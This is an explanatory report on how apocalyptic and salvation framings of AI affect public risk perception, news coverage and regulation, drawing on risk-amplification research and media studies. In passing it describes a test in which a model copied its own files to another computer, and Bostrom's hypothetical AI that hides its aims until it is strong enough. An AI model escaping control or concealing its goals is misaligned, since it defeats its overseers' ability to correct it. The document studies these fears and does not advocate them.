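# How apocalyptic and salvation framings of AI affect public risk perception and regulation

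## What are apocalyptic and salvation framings, and how does a society amplify or play down a risk?

An apocalyptic framing presents artificial intelligence (AI) as the end of humanity or of the present world, often with a prophet, a deadline and a final judgement. A salvation framing presents it as deliverance from disease, scarcity, work or death. People often describe AI in these terms, including in popular science books, in fiction and in what AI companies say about themselves. A practical question is whether these framings change how much people worry, which experts they trust and what laws governments pass.

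Psychologists and geographers have spent decades studying why the public fears some technologies and not others, and scholars of religion have traced where apocalyptic and salvation stories come from. Nuclear power, genetically modified food and nanotechnology also prompted both promises and alarm before AI did. A warning can take the form of a sermon and still be correct, so none of this work can establish how dangerous AI is, only how people come to see it that way and how they respond.

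### Framing, evidence and prominence

Framing a subject means describing it through selected aspects, so that the audience judges it by those aspects. Suppose an AI company publishes a test in which its model copied its own files to another computer. The test is new evidence, and people who learn of it may reasonably change their views of AI. If one newspaper calls the test "the first escape" and another calls it "a bug caught in the lab", their readers get the same facts with different framings. If every newspaper runs the story for two weeks, readers will probably rank AI higher among the country's problems, whatever they believe about it. Communication researchers call this effect agenda-setting.

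In practice, the three are mixed. *Coping with Stigma* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1997) describes the case of Oxnard, a Californian town that the state was considering in the 1970s as a site for a liquefied natural gas terminal. Opponents circulated maps of the town under a cloud of exploding vapour, one for each wind direction, so that any resident could find their own house under the cloud on at least one map. The worst-case scenarios behind the maps included death tolls but no probabilities. For one scenario, with 130,000 deaths, the federal regulator estimated a probability of one in a number with more than fifty zeros, which is also hard to take literally. The state legislature then rewrote its siting rules in a way that excluded Oxnard.

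Even if the maps were accurate in every detail, leaving out the odds was framing. Residents did learn from the maps how far a cloud might travel. To measure the effect of framing alone, a researcher would have to give two groups the same facts and vary only the description.

### One story with two endings

Apocalyptic stories follow a fairly fixed order. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, sets out six stages and fills each one from the AI debate:

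1. A soiled present: human bodies are imperfect and human intelligence is in trouble.
2. Prophecy: an era of superhuman intelligence is coming, and with it freedom from the mortal body.
3. Tribulation: people lose their jobs and society goes through upheaval.
4. Crisis: humanity's survival depends on whether the superintelligence shares human values.
5. Intervention: God steps in, or, in the AI version, a researcher solves the "alignment problem" of getting an AI to want what people want.
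6. Utopia: abundance, life on other planets, minds living on in digital form.

Doom and salvation are two endings of one story about AI. The doom version leaves out the rescue and ends at the crisis, with everyone dead. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that machines would quickly surpass human intelligence, and that at about the same time people would learn to copy their minds into machines. People would then live forever and bring back the dead as simulations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI built to make paperclips. It becomes far more capable than its makers, may hide its aims until it is strong enough, and then uses up the Earth's resources, including people, to make paperclips. In both stories the machine quickly overtakes humanity and ordinary history stops, but they differ in whether the machine's goals happen to suit us.

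Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the fullest study of the hopeful version, which he called "Apocalyptic AI". In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) argues that early Jewish and Christian apocalypses share alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) finds all three elements in Moravec and Kurzweil. The slow, forgetful brain replaces the sinful body, software replaces the angelic body, and cyberspace replaces the kingdom of God. Most of these writers reject the God of the Bible, but they still treat the outcome as certain, with evolution and the exponential growth of computing power guaranteeing it in place of a divine plan.

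(A warning about words. Scholars of religion use "apocalypse" for the whole drama, new heaven included, so Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI" is mostly good news. In the terms defined above, Moravec and Kurzweil offer a salvation framing.)

Novelists took the same material and looked for what could go wrong with it. Charles Stross wrote about domineering machines, some of which use uploaded human minds as currency. Geraci thinks such books still spread the underlying ideas by making them familiar, though he bases this on his own reading and not on a survey of readers. His comparison with Japan is more telling, because it shows that the technology doesn't determine the story people tell about it. When Japanese factories first brought in robots, Shinto priests often performed rites for them. In Shinto, sacred power can reside in manufactured objects, so robots could have a place in the world without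 an apocalypse coming first.

Thelot goes further than Geraci, concluding that AI warnings should matter less to policy because they resemble old prophecies. That doesn't follow, because the resemblance has no bearing on whether the warnings are true. A better argument would start from the track record of such prophecies, and Thelot does cite a list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world. But a prophecy of human extinction could never appear on that list as fulfilled, since nobody would be left to record it. Most of the listed prophecies also came from religious traditions, whereas at least some claims about AI concern the behaviour of systems that people can test. Geraci is more careful, and wants the religious content discussed openly because it shapes public debate "whether or not" the promises are plausible.

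### How a society turns a risk up or down

The best-known account of how public concern grows or shrinks is *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988). It seeks to explain why some hazards that technical experts rate as minor set off enormous public reactions and economic damage, while others that experts rate as serious draw little public concern. Its explanation borrows from communications theory, in which a signal passes along a chain of transmitters, and each one strengthens some parts of the signal, weakens others and sends on a new version.

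The process starts with a risk event, which for Kasperson and colleagues could be an accident, a leak, a discovery of pollution or just a report of harm. A claim can also start the process. *Media amplification under the floodlight* (Bryce, Dowling and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which broad media coverage raised concern with no single event behind it. AI is closer to this case, because the worst fears about it concern something that hasn't happened.

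The next factor is the signal, meaning what people think the event reveals about the hazard. A train crash that kills many may cause little wider disturbance because people think they understand trains, while a small mishap in a nuclear reactor or a gene-splicing laboratory can cause a great deal if people read it as a sign that nobody is in control. Kasperson and colleagues listed such events and the message the public might take from each. Two of their examples apply equally to AI. When an official resigns for reasons of conscience, people infer that the managers are hiding something, and when scientists dispute a study, people infer that the experts don't understand the hazard.

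The signal then reaches the amplification stations: scientists, the agencies that manage the risk, news media, campaign groups, opinion leaders, friends and co-workers. Each station discards most of what it receives, interprets the rest, attaches values to it, checks it against the views of its peers and passes on a new message. Scientists are often the first station, and with AI, experts' own statements set off much of the concern. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency studied the fumigant ethylene dibromide amid intense worry about food and groundwater. It concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that leaded petrol was a significant source. Politicians, journalists and the public therefore heard from the start about contaminated food and water, but not about exposure through the air.

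In an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues, information became shorter and less accurate as it passed along chains of ten people. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) recounts this experiment in a review of later work. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe the outcome as amplification of the risk.

Kasperson and colleagues name four properties of information that affect how much a station amplifies it: its volume, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what it symbolises. Volume matters even when the coverage is balanced, because reassurance may not cancel a frightening message. The physicist Alvin Weinberg remarked that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. The effect of volume is essentially agenda-setting. Framing involves drama and symbols, such as the mushroom cloud that people associate with nuclear power.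 Kasperson and colleagues suspected that adding or deleting symbols might be the most powerful way to change a message, though they offered no measurement to support this. If they were right, apocalyptic framing should be powerful, since few symbols are stronger than the end of the world. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes the whole process as continuous framing and reframing by successive social actors.

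People then interpret what they hear through mental shortcuts and their values, political groups take sides, and places or products acquire a stigma. The consequences spread like ripples, first to the victims, then to the company or agency responsible, then to the rest of the industry and sometimes to unrelated technologies. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, rival French cheesemakers were at first delighted, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, then fell by more than 25%. These wider effects can even increase the physical danger. After the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979, operators around the world shut down and restarted their plants more often for safety checks, although these are the riskiest phases of running a reactor.

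The same stations can also play down a risk, which is called attenuation. In the 1980s the public took little interest in the dangers of indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt, although experts had documented them thoroughly. Some attenuation is unavoidable because nobody can worry about everything, but it can also be deadly. Cantor and colleagues, whose study the 2022 review summarises, found that a muted response to rising signals about opioids before 2011 let the American opioid crisis grow into a national emergency. News of one hazard can also displace news of others. Bryce and colleagues analysed 271,854 US news articles from 2000 to 2021 and found that COVID-19 coverage reduced other reporting on risk.

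A salvation framing seems likely to attenuate the perceived risk of AI, since someone who expects a cure for cancer may tolerate a good deal of risk, but experiments have to establish whether it does. Media coverage may well amplify and attenuate the risk at the same time. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation*, which applies the framework to generative AI, starts from the premise that public discussion of these systems moves between celebration and caution. A study by Hopfer and colleagues, also in the 2022 review, showed that social media can amplify a risk for one audience while attenuating it for another.

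### Goiânia, 1987

A radiation accident in Goiânia, a Brazilian city of about a million people, went through all of these stages, starting with attenuation. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Radiation sources* reports that a private clinic moved at the end of 1985 and left behind a cancer-treatment machine containing radioactive caesium-137, without notifying the licensing authority. The lethal machine sat in a partly demolished building for nearly two years, and no station passed on any information about it. On 13 September 1987 two scavengers took the source assembly home for scrap. The junkyard owner who bought the remains noticed that the material glowed blue in the dark. Friends and relatives came to see it, and several families took home fragments the size of rice grains. Some people daubed the powder on their skin. A physician did not recognise the symptoms of radiation exposure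 until 28 September, and a physicist detected high radiation levels the next day.

Twenty people needed hospital treatment, and four of them died. The IAEA's full report, *The radiological accident in Goiania* (1988), lists 28 people with radiation burns. Monitoring teams screened about 112,000 people and found 249 contaminated, or roughly one in 450.

The social and economic effects spread much further than the caesium. *The Reality of Perception* (Petterson, 1988) draws on fieldwork in Goiânia in November 1987 and the following spring. It puts the number of people screened at 125,000 and stresses that the authorities had tried to discourage people from coming. Among the first 60,000, about 5,000 had rashes, vomiting, diarrhoea or similar symptoms, but none of them was contaminated. Within two weeks of the announcement, the wholesale value of the state's farm produce had halved, though the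 main crops grew outside the city and nobody had found any contamination in them. Hotels in other parts of Brazil turned Goiânia residents away, and airline pilots refused to fly with them. In São Paulo, people stoned cars with Goiânia plates. More than 8,000 residents obtained official certificates that they were not contaminated.

Some of the stations had their own interests. Petterson reports that rival states played up the contamination to manipulate the prices of goods from the region, and that a Green politician brought in a German physicist whose exaggerated radiation readings appeared in the press.

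The accident also affected law and regulation. The state of Rio de Janeiro, one of the country's largest users of nuclear materials, quickly banned the burial of nuclear waste on its territory. The IAEA found that officials in Goiânia, under political and public pressure, set clean-up limits substantially stricter than a cost-benefit analysis would have produced. These limits account for much of the 3,500 cubic metres of waste, which filled more than 275 lorries. Other regulatory ripple effects look like clear improvements. *Goiania's Legacy*, an article carried by the International Radiation Protection Association, describes rigorous international safety standards for radioactive sources that followed the accident, and a 2008 recommendation by the US National Research Council to replace caesium chloride with safer alternatives.

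Petterson treats the queue for the Geiger counters as a response to perceived risk alone, which seems too hasty. A radioactive powder had been passing from hand to hand for days before the authorities knew, and getting checked was a sensible way for people to find out whether they were contaminated. The same can't be said of stoning cars, yet "amplification" covers both reactions without distinguishing them.

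### Dread and unfamiliarity

Technical analysts usually define a risk as the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. A one-in-ten chance of ten deaths comes to one expected death, and so does a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths, but most people do not feel that these two risks are equal. Research on how laypeople judge risk found that they also care whether they chose the exposure, whether they can influence it, how familiar the hazard is and whether it could cause a catastrophe.

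Much of how people perceive a risk depends on two qualities, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is the sense that a hazard is uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. Unfamiliarity is the sense that it is new and poorly understood, even by science. Nuclear power, which lay people have tended to rate as riskier than experts do, combines the two. According to Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, events that people dread or understand poorly have the greatest potential for ripple effects, and distrust of the institutions in charge adds to that potential. *Social amplification of risk*, an early study of 128 hazard events, provides some evidence that reactions follow such features in a regular way. It found that amplification substantially shaped the social and economic damage and varied systematically with the characteristics of the risks.

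None of this makes the lay view a mistake. Kunreuther and Slovic do think that people often focus on the outcome and neglect the odds, as in Oxnard. But multiplying the odds by the harm leaves out who bears the harm, whether they agreed to it, and what happens to later generations. With human extinction, the loss of those generations is most of what is at stake.

An apocalyptic framing puts AI at the extreme on both qualities by presenting it as beyond control, fatal to everyone, and without precedent. Yet a person who asks a chatbot for recipes every evening knows AI as something familiar that they can switch off. Kasperson and colleagues observe that direct experience can reassure people, as with driving, or alarm them, as with floods. The framework does not predict which impression of AI will have more influence.

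### Amplified compared with what?

Arie Rip and Steve Rayner raised the main objection in 1988, in the same volume of the same journal. "Amplifying" a risk means making it seem larger than it did before or than it should, but the framework has no way to measure how large it should seem. A researcher can count how often people on Twitter mention the Zika virus, as a blogger points out in the James Hutton Institute's *It was like the Titanic*, but can't determine how many mentions are too many. Bearth and Siegrist (2022), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, add that the word implies that somebody knows the right level of concern and deserves the public's trust. The terms are also political, because calling a risk "amplified" discredits the people who worry about it, and calling it "attenuated" is a way of lobbying for action.

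In their first article, Kasperson and colleagues denied that there is a "true" risk which society then distorts. They argued that public response is part of the risk, because lost livelihoods and lost trust are also harms, and that amplification can even correct a technical assessment that counts only deaths and injuries. Sellers in Goiás, for example, lost half the value of their produce regardless of the radiation readings. But the argument is only partly convincing. In the same article, they define their puzzle by hazards that are minor "as assessed by technical experts" and worry that people respond too little to smoking and radon, and both of these require a baseline risk to compare the response against.

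The 2022 restatement concedes more. It cites Busby and Duckett, who would study how groups come to see each other as hysterical or complacent instead of asking which group is right. It also accepts that the opioid researchers could use the framework to trace how signals spread, but not to judge whether society had responded appropriately. Bearth and Siegrist think nobody can test the framework empirically as a model, but they value it as a guide to the factors researchers should examine. Bryce and colleagues partly address the problem by comparing coverage of an event with the usual coverage of risks in the same category. Fourteen events stand out by that standard, which provides a baseline for attention but not for danger. The term "amplification" is most defensible when it means only that concern is higher than it was at an earlier date, or higher than among people who never got the message.

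The difficulty is greater for AI than for most hazards. Perhaps the nearest parallel is British beef in 1997. After a dozen young people died of a brain disease that might have come from cattle, farmers lost hundreds of thousands of animals to slaughter. Kunreuther and Slovic wrote at the time that this was either a public health miracle or a wild exaggeration, and that scientists could not yet tell which. The mass epidemic that some feared has not come, but this doesn't settle the question, because the slaughter may have helped prevent it.

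People assessing the risk from beef could at least count cases. Experts on AI disagree about the baseline risk itself, with some giving human extinction a substantial chance and others almost none, and there is no past frequency to settle the dispute. The outcome wouldn't settle it either, because nobody would be left to check the forecasts after an extinction, and survival would be consistent with a danger that was averted or one that was only imagined. A frightened resident of Goiânia could find out within minutes, from a Geiger counter, whether they were one of the 249 people contaminated. There is no comparable test for whether public fear of AI is a panic or public calm is a form of denial. People who make either claim are taking a side in the experts' dispute, and in the framework's terms they are amplification stations themselves.

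## Who describes AI in these terms, and how much of the coverage does so?

Neri and Cozman applied the amplification framework to Twitter posts about AI from 2007 to 2018 to find out when a significant number began to link AI with risk, and who or what prompted the change. They found that this happened after the fourth quarter of 2014, and that the posts mostly linked AI with existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Experts prompted the change by taking public positions. No disaster had happened, whereas a technology usually gets a reputation for danger after something goes wrong.

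The timing fits two remarks that newspapers around the world repeated. In October 2014 the entrepreneur Elon Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that with AI "we are summoning the demon". In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Neither man was an AI researcher, so "experts" has to include people whose authority came from outside the field. Neri and Cozman also didn't trace how the warnings passed from one account to the next, which they say would take a network analysis. Their case that experts caused the change therefore rests heavily on timing, though the lack of any accident that could explain the change supports it.

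According to Neri and Cozman, the effects of the warnings also included new companies and institutes. One of those companies was OpenAI, which is now very important. Sam Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and ten months later he, Musk and others founded OpenAI to build such intelligence.

### Who warns and who promises

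The best-known warning is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement is very brief for apocalyptic writing, and it doesn't specify when or how extinction might happen. That probably made it easier for people who disagreed on other questions to sign.

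Campaigners and authors go further. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, had asked in an open letter two months earlier, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run a small research institute in California, published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mean the title literally, but their prediction is conditional. They argue that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, and they want governments to make sure that nobody does.

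Politicians have passed the message on. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, note that Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, echoed the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. This was new for official Europe. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, the lists of AI risks in a US government document of 2016 and a Commission document of 2021 did not mention the collapse of society. (AlgorithmWatch is a campaign group, and its title gives its own view of who gains from the change.)

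The promises come mainly from people who build AI or invest in it. The investor Marc Andreessen titled a 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. A more careful and detailed example is *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published in October 2024. Amodei imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" that makes 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. He expects it to prevent or treat nearly all infectious disease, eliminate most cancer and perhaps double the human lifespan. The essay is a salvation framing as defined here because it offers deliverance from most disease. But Amodei gives reasons for his forecasts and names the obstacles, and he says, apparently sincerely, that he dislikes hearing AI leaders talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation".

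Some company heads use both framings. Amodei signed the extinction statement and wrote the hopeful essay, then in January 2026 published a companion piece on the dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which cautions against thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious" way. Altman, who signed the same statement, opened *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." That essay is mostly cheerful and promises intelligence "too cheap to meter", a phrase from early advertising for nuclear electricity. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Altman, Amodei and Musk have put the probability of an AI catastrophe at roughly 10–25%, and notes that all three were still building the technology at full speed.

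Someone who believes that machines will soon far surpass people can reasonably both expect wonders and fear disaster, so holding both views is less contradictory than it appears. Whether that belief justifies building the machines is a separate question.

### The critics

Many critics reject that belief. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that both utopian and dystopian accounts treat AI as "akin to a separate species". Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be more like electricity, which changed nearly everything over several decades and remained under human control.

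Other critics criticize the people who give the warnings. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' statements on AI risk into chains of reasoning. One speaker argues that talk of doom resembles a new religion and does harm once it controls regulation. Another attributes such talk to male status anxiety, and two blame fiction and culture. These are individual opinions, and like Thelot's comparison with old prophecies, they do not establish whether the warnings are true.

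*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that the critics make their case mostly in blog posts, opinion pieces and social media, and that hardly any scholarly publications set it out systematically. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Human-IST, a Swiss research institute, published a summary of the review in 2026 that describes a fragmented field with "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". Journalists therefore have no settled literature against which to check either side's confident statements.

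The dispute over doom is only part of how people argue about AI. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They sort the arguments into three debates: how developers should make AI, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and how people should use it. The debate about use includes whether to slow down or speed up, the question on which warnings and promises conflict most directly.

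### Now there are incidents

People who warn about AI can now cite a steady supply of events, which they could not do in 2014. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that entries in the AI Incident Database, a crowd-sourced collection of media reports, rose 50% year on year from 2022 to 2024. By October 2025, that year's count had passed the 2024 total. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor based on news reports. By late June 2026 it listed about 16,133 incidents and hazards, a hazard being an event that could plausibly have led to harm.

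Both counts depend on what journalists report, so more entries could mean more harm or just more journalists covering AI. The OECD's team tried to allow for this by dividing the number of incidents by the number of all AI events in the news. OECD (2026) researchers told a conference in January that the number of incidents is rising but the proportion is stable. This suggests that bad news about AI has increased mainly because news about AI has increased. A count of news stories can't show whether the rate of harm per use of AI is rising or falling.

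The incidents also differ in kind from the disaster that Musk and Hawking had in mind. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracks themes that include synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. People may still see a fraud committed with a cloned voice as a sign that nobody is in control, but they may equally see it as ordinary crime with a new tool.

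### Does doom dominate the news?

Several research teams have counted how often news coverage describes AI in these terms, and their results do not support the view, held by many people in the technology industry, that the coverage is relentlessly negative. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, describes computer scientists who complain in private about this negativity and about an obsession with "killer robots".

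*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the broadest count. It covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model, GPT-4o, identified 16,312 articles that described a negative effect of AI, then sorted the effects into categories. An article could fall into several categories.

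| Kind of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles reporting harms |
|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, deception, elections) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights (privacy, bias, copyright) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (over-reliance, mental health) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (abuse material, toxic speech) | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

About 1,180 of the 42,853 articles about AI, or under 3%, fall into the existential category. This category covers extinction as well as loss of control that leads to war or cyber conflict.

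The 7% figure is rough, but the true share could not plausibly be a majority. GPT-4o did poorly overall when checked against a sample that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, and the team kept only the six categories in which it caught at least 70% of the relevant cases. If it missed 30% of existential stories and never wrongly added one, the true share would be about 10% of the articles reporting harms. The team could also download only about a quarter of the articles it wanted, partly because of paywalls, so the count leaves out much of what subscribers read.

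News coverage before ChatGPT also focused mostly on near-term risks. Nguyen (2023), in *How news media frame data risks in their coverage of big data*, examined 5,423 British and American articles from 2010 to 2021 and identified the risks of privacy invasion, discrimination, cybersecurity and false information. The study was about the risks of data, however, so extinction was unlikely to appear in it.

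### Negative compared with what?

North American coverage of AI is more cautious than coverage elsewhere. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used two language models to extract the moral of 8,924 articles about AI from 12 large English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The North American morals leaned towards scepticism, risk, greed and bias, while those from the other regions placed more emphasis on progress, prosperity and cooperation.

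Piper and Pearman then ran the same analysis on 4,000 articles that mentioned AI only in passing or by accident (a search for "AI" also finds Air India). In North America, an article about AI had a 33% chance of being negative, compared with 41% for an article in this second group.

They also report that North America's lead in cautionary morals shrinks from 15 percentage points to 5 once they adjust for each article's tone. This is weaker evidence than it looks. Warning about AI is likely to make a story negative, so adjusting for tone removes some of the caution they set out to explain. The comparison with other news doesn't have this problem.

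State control can push coverage toward optimism. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites an analysis which found that Chinese state-aligned media consistently expressed national pride and optimism about AI and almost never mentioned risk.

### Left and right

In the 27-country sample, outlets on the right wrote about existential risk in 9.1% of their articles on harms, compared with 6.8% for outlets on the left. Europe and the Middle East had the highest regional shares, at about 9%, and Africa had the lowest.

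*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) looked more closely at six countries: the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It found 12,385 articles reporting harms and sorted them using a different list of seven risks, on which GPT-4o's labels matched human labels much better. Priorities varied by country, with socioeconomic and environmental harm appearing in 45% of the South African articles but 25% of the Israeli ones. Deliberate misuse of AI appeared in 39% of the Australian articles and 31% of the American ones.

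In the United States, right-wing and left-wing outlets differed both in how often they reported certain AI risks and in what they said about them. Right-wing outlets reported misuse in 43% of their articles and left-wing outlets in 36%. The right-wing outlets worried that governments or companies would make AI "woke" and use it against conservatives, whereas the left-wing ones worried that it would spread far-right conspiracy theories. Discrimination appeared in 36% of right-wing articles and 25% of left-wing ones, again with different victims. Right-wing outlets described Google's Gemini drawing the American founders as people of colour, while left-wing outlets described mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour.

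About 20% of the American articles fell into a category called AI system safety, failures and limitations, which includes extinction but also chatbots that don't work well, so the figure doesn't measure coverage of extinction alone. Left-wing outlets mostly wrote about such failures, including guardrails that users could easily break. Right-wing outlets wrote more about AI that might "annihilate" humankind or escape control. The pattern is worth checking on new data, because right-wing outlets supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles and both studies draw on the same news database for the same period. So far, it gives little support to the idea that apocalyptic framing is mainly left-wing.

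### The first half of 2026

Those samples end in 2024. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), a report by the media-monitoring firm CARMA, covers 6,006 articles published by leading outlets in 45 markets between January and June 2026. Positive articles fell from 57% in 2025 to 47%, and negative ones rose from 13% to 28%. Still, opportunities made up 67% of the mentions of opportunity or risk, and Sanchis calls the treatment of risk "moderate rather than alarmist". CARMA tracked "AI as an existential threat" as a separate narrative, but it was not among the four most common, which were AI as a productivity miracle, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner and the arms race.

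CARMA sells advice to public relations departments and says little about how it classified the articles, so its exact percentages deserve some caution. Its 2025 results partly support the view that apocalyptic framing is widespread, because the leading risk in the coverage it studied was AI operating beyond meaningful human oversight, which is at least related to the apocalyptic story. In 2026 cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons overtook it. The data stop in June, and coverage may have changed since September, when, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of extinction.

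Salvation doesn't dominate the coverage either, at least in the strict sense. None of these studies counted articles that promise an end to disease, scarcity or death, and the good news that CARMA found was mostly about productivity and economic growth. The closest finding comes from a 2018 British study, described by Nielsen, whose researchers thought the coverage led readers to expect technologies "capable of solving nearly any problem". Nearly 60% of the articles in that study centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements, and industry supplied a third of the sources, almost twice as many as universities did. In CARMA's 2026 data, chief executives and other senior executives made up 55% of the leading commentators and academics 14%. Coverage that quoted chief executives was also the most positive. So the people who describe AI in both apocalyptic and salvation terms appear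 in the news mostly when they are being hopeful.

### What Korean readers talked about instead

Even a count of every article would not show what readers take from them. In *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, Kim and Jung (2025) compared South Korean news coverage of generative AI with readers' comments on it. They gathered 56,468 articles published between January 2023 and June 2024 from Naver, the country's largest news portal, and up to ten of the most-liked comments under each, 68,393 in all. They then used software to group the articles' sentences and the comments by topic.

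The largest topics in the news were business adoption, robots, new products, the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, and the stock market. The largest topic in the comments was short selling, which small investors blamed for holding down Korean chip shares. The next largest were iPhones versus Galaxy phones, internet companies, the regulation of games, losses on cryptocurrency, and electric cars. One commenter predicted a world like the film *Terminator*, with machines keeping people as servants, but the software classified the comment under cryptocurrency.

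Kim and Jung compared risk perceptions by measuring how closely the wording of topics in news articles and reader comments matched the definitions of 22 known risks of generative AI. The closest match was cybersecurity for articles and misuse for comments. Jobs ranked among the top five risks in comments but not in articles. The Korean government's guidelines put the most emphasis on leaks of sensitive information and false outputs. Kim and Jung conclude that the media amplified risk, but that the effect was largely confined to the media because readers had their own priorities.

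That conclusion is plausible, but the risk scores support it only weakly. All of them are low, and three of the top five in the comments fall below the level that Kim and Jung treat as meaningful. Extinction is not among the 22 risks, so this part of the study could not have detected an apocalyptic framing. The topics are better evidence because the software formed them without a list, and the end of the world was not among the top six in either the articles or the comments. But people who comment on business news are only part of the public, and they can only react to the articles they read.

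Elsewhere, alarming material seems to attract a disproportionate share of attention. Kim and Jung cite a study by Schwarz of 501 of the most-viewed YouTube videos about AI, in which videos that emphasized the threat to society more tended to draw more views and comments. That might explain how engineers can feel that killer robots are everywhere in coverage of AI when fewer than one article in thirty mentions anything of the kind. But Schwarz studied only popular videos, so the sample leaves out alarming ones that few people watched.

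## Do warnings of doom make people more worried, and do they crowd out present harms?

Few articles describe AI as the end of humanity, but those that do might still strongly affect their readers. One prediction is that they raise concern about AI in general. Someone who has just read that AI could kill everyone may also start to worry about the software that screens job applications, because in both cases nobody seems to be in control.

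The rival prediction is that warnings of extinction make people pay less attention to AI's harms. Extinction may seem so frightening or so remote that people go numb and stop listening. Or they may listen closely and have less attention left for bias, job losses and misinformation. Critics of the AI companies usually mean this second effect when they call talk of doom a distraction.

### The case that doom is a distraction

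In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line to dispute it. Three years later, Lennard (2026) made a similar argument to *Nature*'s in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. Lennard objected that presenting a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption means asking people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while technology executives get very rich.

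The crowding-out argument is most convincing as a claim about institutions. Legislative committees have limited time for hearings and newspapers have limited front-page space, so attention to extinction may leave less room for bias and fraud, even if voters stay as worried about them as before. AI companies would benefit from this shift even if everyone warning of extinction is sincere. A law that applies only to systems more powerful than any in existence costs them nothing today, whereas a law on biased lending software would cost them money immediately. Warning of extinction also lets a chief executive appear before legislators as an expert rather than as someone answering for harm. The people AI already harms often have little political influence, so losing attention would hurt them most.

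*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* considers four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction. They say it attracts investment and hype, lets executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about the future. The paper finds little support for any of these claims. The release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and executives dominated policy debates in other industries long before anyone worried about AI. Telling the public that a product might kill everyone is also a risky way for a company to avoid regulation.

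The paper adds that the tobacco and energy industries typically played down the dangers of their products. That comparison shows that a company advertising its own danger would be unusual, but the heads of AI companies did sign the extinction statement, so something unusual has happened. (One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group.)

### What five headlines did

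Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the main test of whether warnings of doom distract individuals from AI's present harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June, all through the online panel Prolific, and nobody took part twice.

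Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep differences in tone or political slant from affecting the results. The groups still read about different subjects, so the experiments measure the effect of doom stories as a whole, not of framing alone.

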